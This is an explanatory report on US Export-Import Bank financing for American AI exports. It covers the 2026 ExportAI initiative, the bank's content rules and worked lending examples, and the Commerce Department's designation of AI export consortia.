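# US Export-Import Bank financing for American AI exports

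## Export credit and the Export-Import Bank

On 21 May 2026 the board of the Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) voted 3–0 to create ExportAI (Fang and Fu, *US Export Credit Agency Passes AI Initiative*, 2026). Under ExportAI, EXIM offers loans, loan guarantees and insurance on easier terms than usual for foreign purchases of American AI hardware, software and services. EXIM now calls the initiative ExportSI because an executive order of 29 September 2026 changed the federal government's term for AI to "super intelligence".

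The bank is the official export credit agency of the United States, which means it provides loans, guarantees and insurance to help foreigners buy American exports. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1934, during the Great Depression, and Congress gave it its present charter in 1945. One of its two predecessors was created to lend to the Soviet Union and the other to Cuba, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Export-Import Bank of the United States* (2026). So ExportAI's mix of trade promotion and foreign policy is not new. More than 90 governments run at least 117 export credit agencies. Historically these agencies were lenders of last resort, but many governments now also use them for aims such as energy security or a foothold in new technologies.

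### Why a foreign buyer may struggle to borrow

Suppose a telecoms company in a middle-income country wants to buy $200 million of American servers, cooling equipment and software for a data centre. The supplier wants payment on delivery, but the data centre will take ten years to earn back its cost, so the company has to borrow. Local banks may charge what an older EXIM guide for exporters called "prohibitively expensive borrowing rates".

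Lenders abroad have cheaper money but face more risk. The buyer might go bankrupt, which is commercial risk. A solvent buyer might also fail to pay because of a war, or because its government seizes its property or stops it from changing local currency into dollars. This is political risk, and a lender in New York can do little about it. Small firms with limited collateral and companies building costly infrastructure have the most trouble raising money. In a financial crisis, commercial banks may pull back even from good borrowers, and demand for the Export-Import Bank's loans can rise, as it did in 2008 and 2009.

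The exporter could solve the problem by letting the customer pay later. But then the exporter carries the risk, and waits for its cash.

### The four products

The simplest product is the direct loan, in which the bank lends government money to the foreign buyer and takes the loss if the buyer defaults. According to EXIM's *Fixed-Rate Term Financing for International Buyers*, the loan can cover up to 85% of the supply contract, depending on its US content, and can generally run for up to 15 years. The buyer pays at least 15% of the price in cash. The interest rate is fixed at the Commercial Interest Reference Rate, a benchmark from an international agreement described below. The bank also charges an exposure fee for taking on the risk of default, which rises with that risk, and a commitment fee of 0.5% on any undrawn part of the loan.

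With a loan guarantee, a commercial bank lends the money instead. The lender pays the exporter once the goods ship, and the buyer repays the lender in instalments. If the buyer stops paying, the Export-Import Bank pays the lender the outstanding principal and interest and takes over the claim on the buyer. The "85 percent guarantee" often mentioned in descriptions of this product refers to the share of the contract price that the guaranteed loan can finance. The Export-Import Bank covers all of that loan, so the lender holds what amounts to a promise from the US government. The lender and buyer negotiate the interest rate. In August 2025, before ExportAI existed, the Export-Import Bank approved a $66.1 million guarantee of this kind so that Cybastion, a company based in Washington, D.C., could build a national data centre in Côte d'Ivoire.

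Export credit insurance suits exporters that let customers pay later. If the buyer fails to pay for a reason the policy covers, EXIM compensates the exporter. Financial institutions can also buy the insurance. EXIM's guarantee to a lender is unconditional, whereas an insurance claim succeeds only if the policyholder has met the policy's requirements. In a worked example for exporters, EXIM describes a farm equipment maker that sells $9 million of machinery on five-year credit. After the usual 15% down payment, the buyer would owe $7.65 million, and the manufacturer can sell that debt to a commercial bank, which then collects the payments. Most of the insurance, however, covers credit of a year or less.

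The last product, the working capital guarantee, backs short-term loans from US lenders to US exporters that need cash for materials or inventory to fill foreign orders. The borrower is the exporter, not a foreign buyer. If the exporter defaults, the Export-Import Bank generally covers 90% of the loan and the lender loses the rest. Small businesses account for most of the guarantee's use.

For AI sales, the choice of financing depends mostly on how long the buyer needs to pay. Insurance and guarantees could support shorter purchases such as cloud systems or cybersecurity tools, while a foreign data centre could call for a direct loan or a long-term guarantee, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026). The bank classes repayment over one to seven years as medium-term and anything longer as long-term. It also considers the useful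 life of the goods when setting a repayment period, which presumably counts against very long loans for chips, since chips age much faster than aircraft or power stations.

### What a guarantee saves the buyer

This example uses made-up interest rates and a made-up fee. The telecoms company signs a $200 million contract, pays $30 million down and borrows the other $170 million, which it repays in ten equal yearly instalments of $17 million plus interest on what it still owes. At home it could borrow at 10%. With a guarantee from the Export-Import Bank, an American lender charges 6%, and the company pays the bank an exposure fee of 8% of the loan at the start.

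| | Loan without guarantee | Loan with guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | $170.0 million | $170.0 million |
| Interest rate | 10% | 6% |
| Interest over ten years | $93.5 million | $56.1 million |
| Exposure fee | none | $13.6 million |
| Total cost of borrowing | $93.5 million | $69.7 million |

The buyer saves $23.8 million. This figure slightly overstates the guarantee's benefit, because the buyer pays the fee on day one but saves the interest over a decade. Discounted at the buyer's own 10% borrowing rate, the interest savings are worth about $26.2 million today, still nearly twice the fee. Borrowing at home would be cheaper for the buyer only if the fee exceeded about 15% of the loan.

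The lender can charge 6% because the US government now bears the loss if the company defaults. The company is as likely to default as before, and the government receives $13.6 million for taking on that risk. Taxpayers gain if fees across many such deals exceed the losses, but if fees fall short, the buyer's saving is partly a subsidy. The saving also depends on the gap between the rates with and without the guarantee. A company that could already borrow at 6.5% would lose money by paying an 8% fee, so a guarantee on those terms is worth most to buyers whom private lenders regard as risky.

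### The charter and the board

Congress sets the rules in the bank's charter but does not approve individual deals. The charter expires on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Fitzgerald reported in *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026) that, at the start of December, legislators had not yet decided whether to do so.

Under its central rule, the bank may provide financing only if it has a "reasonable assurance of repayment". To apply this rule, the board relies first on country ratings. A group of federal agencies rates more than 200 markets on ability and willingness to pay, and a country's rating determines whether the bank offers financing there. The bank then grades each medium-term or long-term deal on a scale from 1, the safest, to 11, and generally refuses new deals worse than 8. Even so, 61.5% of the rated approvals in the year to September 2025 were in grades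 that a commercial rating agency would call speculative, according to EXIM's *Annual Management Report*.

The bank must also supplement private capital and not compete with it. It may ask applicants to show that they face foreign competition or cannot get commercial finance at competitive rates. The aim is additionality, which means supporting sales that would not happen without the bank. The bank's terms must be "fully competitive" with those of foreign export credit agencies.

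These rules conflict somewhat. If repayment looks very safe, a private lender would probably make the loan, and if every private lender has refused, it is harder to argue that repayment is reasonably assured. The bank is therefore best suited to loans that are too long, too large or too exposed to politics for a commercial bank but will probably still be repaid. The duty to match foreign agencies widens this range, since it can justify supporting a fairly safe buyer when another government is offering that buyer cheap credit.

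Some narrower provisions also matter for AI. The bank treats US content as a proxy for American jobs and lowers its support when a contract contains less of it. It cannot finance military goods, except some products with both civilian and military uses. It also cannot reject an application on non-commercial grounds, such as human rights, unless the president consults Congress and decides that a refusal is in the national interest.

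The bank's board of directors makes policy and votes on the larger deals. It has five voting seats, which the president fills with the Senate's consent, and no more than three members may belong to one party. Three members make a quorum. Only three seats were filled in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026), so the 3–0 vote for ExportAI could not have taken place if any member had been absent. The board lacked a quorum from 2015 to 2019, and for nearly four years the bank could not approve large long-term deals. Congress has since provided for a temporary board of cabinet-level officials and any remaining members, which takes over after 120 days without a quorum. The temporary board can approve deals but cannot change policy, so it probably could not have created ExportAI.

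Staff can approve transactions below $25 million on their own. The bank must notify Congress before the board gives final approval to certain deals, including those above $100 million.

### The China program and the OECD rules

When Congress last renewed the charter, in December 2019, it ordered the bank to set up the China and Transformational Exports Program. The program is meant to neutralise Chinese export subsidies by offering terms that are, as far as practicable, fully competitive with China's. It is also meant to support American exports in ten listed fields, including artificial intelligence, semiconductors, high-performance computing and quantum computing. Applicants have to prove that a Chinese competitor is involved only if the sale falls outside these fields. Such proof can be hard to find because China publishes so little about its export lending. AI exports were therefore already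 eligible for longer repayment periods and looser content rules than ordinary exports more than six years before ExportAI.

Congress also told the bank to reserve at least 20% of its total financing authority, or $27 billion, for the program. The bank approved $2.1 billion under the program in fiscal 2025, across 59 transactions, and about $8.0 billion from the program's creation to the end of that year. The reserve is 20% of everything the bank may have outstanding, which is far more than one year's approvals, so the program's 23.5% share of fiscal 2025 approvals does not show that the bank met the target. EXIM's *2025 Annual Report* lists energy efficiency, high-performance computing, energy storage and several others as the fields that received the most money that year. AI is not among them, though a data centre may well count as high-performance computing.

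The OECD Arrangement also limits how generous the bank's terms can be. It is an agreement from the 1970s among mostly wealthy countries, including the United States, the members of the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It sets minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods for official export credit that runs for two years or more, and it requires governments to be open about the terms they offer. It does not cover short-term insurance. The Arrangement is meant to make exporters compete on price and quality rather than on which government offers the cheapest loans. Complying also protects governments legally, because World Trade Organization rules do not treat credit on those terms as a prohibited export subsidy.

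China does not participate in the OECD Arrangement on export credits, so its lenders are not bound by the limits that the Export-Import Bank follows. Congress has still told the bank to match Chinese terms "to the extent practicable." The participants loosened some of the limits in 2023, when they raised the maximum repayment period for climate-friendly projects from 18 years to 22.

### The size of the bank, and the unused room under its cap

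In fiscal 2025 the bank approved $8.7 billion of loans, guarantees and insurance to support an estimated $10.1 billion of exports, less than 1% of the US total. Long-term guarantees were the largest item at $3.7 billion, followed by short-term insurance at $2.4 billion. Long-term direct loans came to $1.3 billion. The bank estimates that export credit agencies worldwide provided $123 billion of medium-term and long-term credit in 2025, and that the United States ranked seventh with about $5 billion.

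The bank's total exposure was $34.8 billion on 30 September 2025. This includes outstanding loans, guarantees and insurance, plus money the bank has committed but not yet paid out. Aircraft made up 28% of the total, the largest share of any industry. The law caps exposure at $135 billion, so the bank had about $100 billion of unused capacity.

The cap limits how much risk the bank may carry at once. The unused $100 billion is therefore room for more risk, not money in an account, and nobody has assigned it to AI. Coverage of ExportAI has misread this figure. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*, for instance, describes it as a "capacity pool" for the AI programme to consume. When EXIM (2026) announced ExportAI, it promised "potentially billions in financing" and named no sum.

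AI exports share the bank's unused lending capacity with everything else it finances. In February 2026 the board approved a loan of up to $10 billion for Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals inside the United States. That loan alone could use up a tenth of the capacity, and aircraft, gas projects and railways will continue to need some of it. The bank can extend credit only in response to applications, each of which has to meet the repayment test. It must also keep its default rate below 2%, because reaching that rate would halt new financing.

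The bank's budget also limits its lending. Under federal accounting rules, the bank estimates the present value of the money it expects to pay out and take in on each new loan or guarantee. Fees and interest are often enough to cover the expected losses. When they are not, the bank cannot commit to the deal until it has money from Congress to cover the shortfall. Congress gave it $15 million for this purpose for fiscal 2025. If a batch of risky AI loans had an expected shortfall of 3% of their value (again an illustration), $15 million would support only $500 million of them, even if the bank had more room under the cap. Congress raised the sum to $20 million for fiscal 2026, and the bank has asked for $200 million for fiscal 2027.

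With that larger budget, the bank expects to approve about $15 billion of new financing in fiscal 2027, according to EXIM's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). That forecast is a far better guide than the $100 billion to how much AI exporters could receive in a year, though they would share the $15 billion with every other industry the bank serves.

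## What the bank launched in May 2026 and how it changes an AI sale

ExportAI mainly changes how the Export-Import Bank counts the foreign-made parts of a sale, which determines how much of the price the bank can lend or guarantee. It added no new kind of loan. The bank could already finance AI exports before ExportAI, and did so for the data centre in Côte d'Ivoire.

### The launch

In October 2025 EXIM (2025) announced its support for the American AI Exports Program. The Commerce Department created this programme under Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 to select packages of American AI technology for government help. ExportAI followed in May 2026. EXIM's *Agenda of the Open and Closed Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2026) for 21 May lists ExportAI as the "AI Strategic Advantage Initiative", the only item in open session. The board's three sitting members were chairman John Jovanovic,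 acting vice chairman James Burrows and director Spencer Bachus, according to the Congressional Research Service.

EXIM promised broader financing for AI exports that the Commerce Department has designated as serving the national interest, and less paperwork for the companies selling them. Alper and Nellis, who obtained a one-page summary for Reuters before the vote, reported that Commerce would have to license sensitive technology, such as Nvidia's advanced chips, before the bank could sign a deal. It was not clear which countries or companies would benefit. Nextgov/FCW also saw the summary and found no mention of the dispute then under way over selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

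The policy text the board approved does not appear to be public. EXIM listed the minutes of the May meeting for approval in closed session on its agenda for 20 August. Outsiders therefore have to piece the terms together from the announcement, the bank's programme web page and press accounts of the summary.

The announcement mentioned no money from Congress, so the "potentially billions" in financing would come out of the bank's existing lending authority. The phrase is a guess about demand. In calendar 2025, the bank approved $2.97 billion under the whole China and Transformational Exports Program, according to EXIM's *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition*. Even $2 billion a year for AI alone would be a large change.

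### How the bank counts content

EXIM illustrates its ordinary rules with a $150 million contract for a solar power plant in Angola. Only goods and services that ship from the United States qualify, so the bank first excludes $20 million of items that ship from elsewhere. It then sets aside $50 million of local costs for concrete and labour in Angola. The remaining $80 million, called the net contract price, consists of $70 million of US content and $10 million of foreign parts that ship from the United States.

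The bank will finance 85% of the net contract price or all of the US content, whichever is less. In the Angolan case, it can finance $68 million, because 85% of the net contract price is less than the $70 million of US content. It can also support local costs of up to 40% or 50% of the net contract price, which here adds $40 million. Total support is $108 million, and the buyer must fund the other $42 million.

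Under this formula, foreign parts don't reduce the bank's support until they exceed 15% of the net contract price. Beyond that, each extra dollar of foreign parts reduces it by a dollar. If the Angolan equipment had contained $30 million of foreign parts instead of $10 million, the bank could have financed only $50 million of the $80 million.

Goods that never pass through the United States can be worse for the buyer because their value is excluded from the net contract price. Each dollar of equipment excluded can reduce support for equipment by 85 cents and support for local costs by up to 50 cents.

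EXIM's *Information Request on U.S. and Foreign Content in Transformational Exports* (Federal Register, 2021) defines US content broadly. It includes American labour, materials and overheads, as well as research, marketing and the exporter's profit. In practice the bank usually calculates US content by subtracting the cost of foreign inputs from the export's price.

The notice gives the example of an American electric car with Mexican tyres. The tyres on the car are eligible foreign content. Spare tyres shipped directly from Mexico to the buyer are ineligible, but they would be eligible if the exporter shipped them from the United States.

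### The 51% rule of 2020

AI exporters have had an easier version of these rules since 17 December 2020, when the board adopted a content policy for the ten fields in the China and Transformational Exports Program. The bank may now support up to 85% of the value of all eligible goods and services in a contract if US content is at least 51% (EXIM, 2020). Previously, medium-term and long-term deals needed at least 85% US content to get full support. For $100 million of equipment that ships from the United States and contains $60 million of US content, the ordinary rules allow $60 million of support and the 2020 rule allows $85 million.

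A sale with less than 51% can still qualify if it meets three conditions. It must advance American leadership over China in the field. The exporter must give the bank a written plan to expand its US workforce in that field over the next three to five years. At least one of seven further factors must also apply, though EXIM did not list them when it announced the policy.

The bank also said it would try to offer better terms, such as lower fees, for sales with more US content. It presumes that Chinese parts are ineligible and subtracts their value from the contract even if they ship from the United States.

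EXIM's *Summary of the Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2020) shows that all three directors backed the policy. They also adopted an amendment from one of them, Judith Pryor, directing staff to study the threshold in each field and to look at alternatives, such as waivers for goods unavailable in the United States. Bachus, another director, said the policy called for future board members to review its effectiveness over the next three to five years. He was still on the board more than five years later and voted for ExportAI.

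The 51% rule kept the shipping condition. The bank's guidance at the time of its 2021 notice covered only foreign content that ships from the United States. The notice also described a broader way of applying the new policy, which would also have covered goods that an American exporter's foreign subsidiaries or suppliers send directly to the buyer. The bank asked companies how much they needed this and said any expansion would have to produce more American jobs.

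### Why AI hardware fits these rules badly

Nvidia and AMD design their AI chips largely in the United States, but the chipmaker TSMC has made most of the advanced ones in Taiwan. Much of the memory comes from South Korea, and contract manufacturers assemble many of the servers in Taiwan or Mexico. A buyer in Nairobi might well have the servers flown in directly from Taiwan or Mexico.

This doesn't necessarily make US content low, because research and profit count towards it. Suppose an American company sells a server for $100,000 and its foreign inputs cost $40,000. If the server leaves from an American airport, it has 60% US content and qualifies for full support under the 2020 rule. If the same server flies directly from Taiwan to Kenya, the calculation excludes its entire price, so the delivery route can matter more than the factory's location.

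An exporter could send everything through the United States, as with the spare tyres, but would have to pay for the detour and accept the delay. EXIM could also share the deal with a foreign export credit agency, if that agency wants to take part. One agency then provides the whole financing package, and the other insures its own country's share of it. EXIM has agreements of this kind with 20 agencies, and in 2025 it used six of them to support about $688 million of US exports, but 51 of the 53 deals were in aviation.

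Software meets the content rules much more easily than hardware, because an AI model or cybersecurity program written by American engineers has few foreign inputs. The rules become a problem when the software is part of a package in which hardware makes up most of the price.

### What ExportAI counts

On its web page for the programme, EXIM offers designated exports "more flexible U.S. content requirements" and says it will include "Modified Eligible Foreign Content". The page does not define that term, and there seems to be no public definition.

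The older definitions narrow what it could mean, however. EXIM describes the change as an expansion of the "financing base". That base already included foreign parts that ship from the United States, so it can grow only if the bank counts something it used to exclude. The obvious candidates are goods that ship directly from other countries and parts made in China. A programme meant to spread American technology before China's is unlikely to start financing Chinese parts. The new category therefore probably covers equipment that ships straight to the buyer from a factory in, say, Taiwan. The bank considered this broader option in 2021.

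EXIM says the change adds over $80 million in support, roughly one-third more, but does not describe the deal behind this figure. If $80 million is a one-third increase, support would have risen from about $240 million to about $320 million.

### One data-centre sale under three sets of rules

The following hypothetical sale would produce a gain of that size. An American company sells data-centre equipment for $380 million. Equipment worth $285 million ships from the United States and contains $85 million of foreign parts, none of them Chinese. The other $95 million is for servers that ship directly from Taiwan to the buyer and are counted as entirely foreign. The example leaves out local construction costs and assumes that the 85% ceiling still applies under ExportAI, since nothing in the launch documents raises it.

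| | Ordinary rules | 2020 rule | ExportAI, if servers from Taiwan count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | $380 million | $380 million | $380 million |
| Net contract price | $285 million | $285 million | $380 million |
| US content | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| US share of net contract price | 70% | 70% | 53% |
| Most the bank can finance | $200 million | $242 million | $323 million |
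| Left for the buyer to find | $180 million | $138 million | $57 million |

ExportAI raises the ceiling by $81 million, or one-third, compared with the 2020 rule. The buyer's own share falls from $138 million to $57 million, which is just the usual 15% down payment. In the telecoms example above, a guarantee saved the buyer 14% of the amount borrowed. At the same rates, guaranteeing another $81 million would save about $11 million over ten years if the buyer could otherwise have borrowed that money at home. A buyer that could not would gain more, since it might have to order less equipment or give up the purchase without the guarantee.

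EXIM describes ExportAI as more flexible than "traditional export financing", so it may be comparing the program with the ordinary rules and not the 2020 rule. If all $380 million of equipment ships from the United States and contains $240 million of US content, the ordinary rules would allow $240 million of support and ExportAI would allow $323 million, again about a third more. But the 2020 rule would also allow $323 million, because US content is 63%. On this reading, AI exporters have been able to get the extra $83 million since 2020. The reference to a new category of foreign content makes this reading less likely, but only the policy text would settle the question.

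The gain could be far larger than a third. In an AI data centre, the servers usually cost more than everything else together, so the part shipped from abroad may well exceed a quarter of the contract. If the proportions were reversed, with $285 million of servers from Taiwan and $95 million of other equipment from the United States, the 2020 rule would allow only $81 million of support. ExportAI could still allow $323 million, four times as much.

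It is less clear that such a sale would qualify. If the equipment from the United States contains $70 million of US content and the bank treats the servers as entirely foreign, US content is 18% of the package. If the bank also counts $155 million of American design, software and profit inside the servers, the share is 59%. The launch documents give neither the counting method nor a minimum US share, so an exporter with a server-heavy package cannot tell from them whether it qualifies.

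The bank has also considered loosening its content rules outside ExportAI. Its August agenda proposed "content policy flexibilities" for locomotives and other rail exports.

### Statements in place of certificates

Under ExportAI, "streamlined exporter statements" replace "detailed certification processes", according to the summary quoted in *Agency Approves ExportAI Initiative in Trump Tech Dominance Push* (Caldwell, 2026). This could save much of the work on a data centre, which may contain thousands of components from many suppliers, some of whom may change between order and delivery.

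According to EXIM, export credit agencies in other countries generally do not require content certificates or shipping documents for each deal, and base their support on a company's past exports or expected sales. Several also offer a "shopping line", a single credit facility that a foreign buyer can use for many purchases with less paperwork. EXIM has no such product, though one of its existing facilities can serve a similar purpose.

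The bank surveyed 112 exporters, lenders and other users about their experience in 2025, before ExportAI, and received 58 replies. Of those who replied, 62% thought the content policy hurt the bank's competitiveness. The share who thought the same of its documentation requirements rose from 33% in 2023 to 45% in 2025. Most respondents were exporters, who would benefit from looser rules, so the survey is better evidence that customers dislike the paperwork than that they lose sales because of it. It also excludes companies that never approached the bank, perhaps because of the paperwork.

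The launch documents do not explain what an exporter statement must contain or how the bank will check it. The bank uses US content as its evidence for American jobs, so a less detailed statement weakens its evidence on a point that supporters and critics already dispute. Chinese parts are also a practical difficulty. If the bank still excludes them, even an exporter filling in a short form needs to know which circuit boards, fans and power supplies came from China.

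### Faster decisions, and what stays the same

EXIM promises faster processing for approved technologies but gives no target time. Designation itself may save some time. Survey respondents and focus groups complained that they often could not tell which deals the bank would consider, and a Commerce Department decision could settle part of that question early. The bank says it will keep its underwriting standards and still require a reasonable assurance of repayment, so designation does not make up for a borrower's weak credit.

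The launch documents also mention no change to the bank's shipping rule. Goods shipped by sea must travel on American-flagged vessels if the bank supports them with a direct loan of any size, or with a guarantee that exceeds $20 million or runs for more than seven years. No other major export credit agency has this requirement, and 64% of survey respondents said it hurt the bank's competitiveness.

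The rule does not apply to servers that travel by air, but it probably would apply to heavy cooling equipment. It is particularly awkward for goods shipped from one foreign port to another. The bank raised this problem in its 2021 notice, when it asked companies what it would cost to use American ships on such routes. If ExportAI now covers these goods, the bank will need to resolve the problem.

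### Which technologies qualify

EXIM's list of eligible technologies runs across the whole chain of products behind an AI service:

- hardware for AI, including chips, servers, storage, networking equipment, cooling systems and other data-centre technology
- data pipelines and systems for labelling data
- AI models and systems
- security and cybersecurity products
- software and applications that use AI

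The list includes companies that do not think of themselves as AI companies, such as makers of cooling equipment. Power generation is not on the list, although a large data centre in a country with a weak grid may need its own supply. Exporters of renewable energy equipment could still use the 2020 rule, since renewable energy is another of the program's ten fields.

The bank renamed the initiative ExportSI to follow Executive Order 14434. Nothing on the bank's page suggests that the terms changed with the name, and exporters still write to an ExportAI email address. The Commerce Department has also adopted the term "super intelligence". By early October, its export promotion arm was using the title *National SI Center* (2026) for the office it is setting up as a national gateway for exporting the technology.

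The Commerce Department has to designate a product on the list before it can get the easier content terms. In mid-November 2026, six months after the vote, the Trump administration was still planning to name the companies in the export programme. Nvidia could be among more than two dozen of them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. An AI exporter without a designation can still apply to the bank, but under the 2020 rule.

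## How the Commerce Department decides which AI exports qualify

The Commerce Department made its first designations on 16 November 2026, almost sixteen months after President Trump ordered the programme behind them and nearly six months after the bank created ExportAI. During those six months, the bank offered easier terms for designated AI exports, but the department had not yet designated any.

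### From the executive order to the call for proposals

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to "establish and implement" the American AI Exports Program. It also required the Secretary to invite proposals from consortia, meaning groups of companies that sell together. Applicants would have at most 90 days to respond.

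Trump also directed the agencies that finance exports to support the chosen packages "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The order cites the legal authority for the Export-Import Bank's loans and guarantees, federal funding for technical assistance and feasibility studies, and equity investments and political risk insurance from the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which backs projects abroad. A committee under the Secretary of State coordinates this support. The order does not change the bank's charter, so a designated export still has to pass the repayment test.

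On 21 October 2025, the ninetieth day, Commerce announced that it was implementing the programme, according to *Press Releases* from the International Trade Administration, the department's export promotion arm. Companies could not yet apply. In late October the department asked the public 28 questions through the Federal Register, including when a foreign country's "national champion" should be able to join a consortium and what the trade-offs were between choosing many consortia and choosing few. Commerce extended the 28 November deadline for comments because companies asked for more time, and it received 238 comments.

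Companies could apply from 1 April 2026, 252 days after the order, until 30 June. The order set no date for the call for proposals, so Commerce could argue that it met its only deadline, though that is a generous reading of "implement". The rollout had seen delays and some confusion before applications opened, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026).

### Full-stack packages and two kinds of consortium

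To apply in the first round, a consortium had to offer a full-stack package, which covers every part of an AI service. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) divides the stack into five layers: hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. These layers closely match the bank's list of eligible technologies. Commerce counts cloud services as part of the hardware layer, so a consortium can offer to rent out computing power instead of selling servers.

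Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has said the administration wanted complete packages because foreign governments, particularly in poorer countries, often struggle to make sense of the American industry's many separate products, while Chinese companies sell simple turnkey systems. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites his remarks and adds that a buyer who commits to American models along with the hardware is less likely to turn to China for software. The institute was less sure that companies would like the format, because they rarely build data centres for a fixed set of applications.

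The April call was for "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams whose packages go on a menu that American officials show to foreign buyers. Each consortium must name at least one target country or region and describe the foreign competition there, but it does not need a customer.

An "on-demand" consortium forms around a single sale and covers only the layers that sale requires, according to *AI Consortia*, the U.S. Department of Commerce's web page for the programme. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that applications for on-demand consortia were due to open on 30 November 2026.

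On-demand consortia should suit the bank better because it lends against a contract with a named borrower, and an entry on a menu may have neither. A server maker that already has a buyer in Nairobi could also apply without first recruiting partners to supply models and data labelling.

Commerce allows foreign buyers to purchase only part of a pre-set package, but the launch documents for ExportAI do not specify whether the bank would finance a sale of servers alone on the same terms as the designated package.

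### Who can take part

Every pre-set consortium has an anchor member, the company that submits the proposal and deals with Commerce. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States and some experience selling abroad. American subsidiaries of foreign groups do not qualify.

The company that supplies the most by value in each layer must be a member of the consortium. Commerce otherwise set no minimum or maximum number of members. A company may join several consortia and fill several layers. In its package, for example, Salesforce uses its own cloud architecture and sells AI agents through its own platform, though some of the models come from other developers.

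Commerce also bars members, subcontractors and local partners with ties to a "country of concern", a term from the defence authorisation act for 2026. The most important of these countries is China. The bar applies to any firm that is incorporated or has its main place of business in such a country, or that is majority-owned by the country, its companies or its citizens. For instance, a Chinese-owned installer in Jakarta could not work on a package for Indonesia.

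Commerce's position on Chinese hardware is less clear. Applicants have to disclose Chinese hardware even if the supplier is outside the consortium. Disclosure would be pointless if Commerce rejected all such hardware, so the department may accept some Chinese components. The bank excludes Chinese parts, so a package containing them could win designation and still lose some of its financing.

### The 51% test for hardware

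Commerce presumes that a package has enough US content if at least 51% of its hardware, by value, is American. The bank's 2020 rule uses the same threshold but applies it to a single contract and counts American research and profit. Commerce applies it to the hardware layer of a whole package and counts value from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and services "associated with the manufacturing".

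The $100,000 server from the earlier example has $40,000 of foreign inputs, so the bank counts it as having 60% US content. Suppose $10,000 of the other $60,000 is US-made parts, and the remaining $50,000 is chip design, other research and profit. If Commerce does not treat design as a service associated with manufacturing, the server has only 10% US content under its test. American-made cooling equipment elsewhere in the package could raise the package's average.

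A consortium that falls below 51% may still qualify, although the call is inconsistent about this. Under one passage, meeting the threshold is required unless the package qualifies for an exception for foreign companies. Under another, a proposal below 51% is "not automatically disqualified", and meeting the threshold does not guarantee designation. Commerce may also ask a consortium to adjust its hardware. The 51% figure therefore looks more like a starting point for negotiation than a fixed cut-off.

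### Models, and the exception for foreign champions

AI models are subject to an ownership test instead of a content test. Americans must own and control at least 51% of any entity that holds a model's intellectual property. Countries of concern, their entities and their citizens may not own or control that entity.

The rule is easier to meet with open-weight models, which developers release for others to download and run. If the developer is not American, an American-owned company can satisfy the 51% requirement by deploying, adapting, securing and supporting the model. An American firm could therefore build a package around an open model from a French developer, but not one from a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, regardless of who ran the servers.

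Commerce can make exceptions for "National Champion Enterprises," foreign companies that supply a package's AI models or the largest share of its hardware. The Secretary of Commerce must decide that their participation advances the American national interest, and they can fill these roles only in packages for their home country. For example, an Indian cloud company could be the main hardware provider in a package for India but not in one for Kenya. The anchor would still have to be American.

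The exception could help with governments that want a local company to own the infrastructure. It may help less with financing, because a larger foreign share of the package leaves less US content for the bank to support.

Press reports have used a similar phrase for American companies. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) uses "national champions" for American firms whose sales abroad the administration wanted to support.

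### The national-interest decision

If a proposal meets these conditions, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to designate it after consulting the departments of State, Energy and War (the renamed Defense Department) and Kratsios's office. The Secretary considers compliance with the rules, the aims of the executive order, cybersecurity, and national security risks, such as who would use the technology and for what. Commerce has no scoring formula and set no limit on the number of designations.

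The call favours packages for markets where buyers are choosing between technology from the United States and from a country of concern, and where American officials could influence the choice. This preference is close to the bank's aim of additionality. But Commerce may designate a package for any market, and applicants do not have to show that their sales depend on government help. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

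Commerce planned to check each proposal for completeness within 14 days (14 business days, according to another part of the call) and then decide within 60 calendar days. Under the slower timetable, even a consortium that applied on the last day would have had an answer by about 19 September. The first designations came eight weeks after that date. Companies that applied in April waited even longer, although Commerce had said it would consider proposals on a rolling basis. These were targets, not legal deadlines, and the 60 days began only once Commerce considered a proposal complete.

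### 78 applications and 33 designations

The number of applications may explain some of the delay. Commerce announced on 6 July that it had received 78, in the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). David Fogel, a senior Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that Commerce and the State Department lacked the staff for their growing work on commercial diplomacy.

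The National SI Center, which Commerce called the National AI Center when it issued the call for proposals, receives applications and coordinates their handling. The programme's own team then reviews them, and the Secretary makes the final decision.

On 16 November Commerce designated 33 consortia under what it now calls the American SI Exports Program, Stan reported. That is 42% of the applications. The acceptance rate could still change, because this was only the first group and consortia that Commerce turns down may submit revised proposals.

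Salesforce confirmed three days later that its package was one of the 33. The company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it is hard to tell how much being included will add to its sales.

### What designation gives a company

A designated package goes on the government's menu. Its sellers also receive "one or more" of four benefits, when officials think this is in the national interest:

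- introductions to foreign governments and advocacy for particular deals
- a chance to present the package at programme events
- priority in the review of export licence applications
- priority referral to the federal agencies that provide finance

Commerce's commitment is weaker than the one in the executive order, under which designated packages "will be supported" with priority access to federal financing. Commerce does not guarantee an export licence, financing, insurance, any specific advocacy or a sale, and it may also help competing American companies outside the programme. A referral may still bring an application to the bank sooner.

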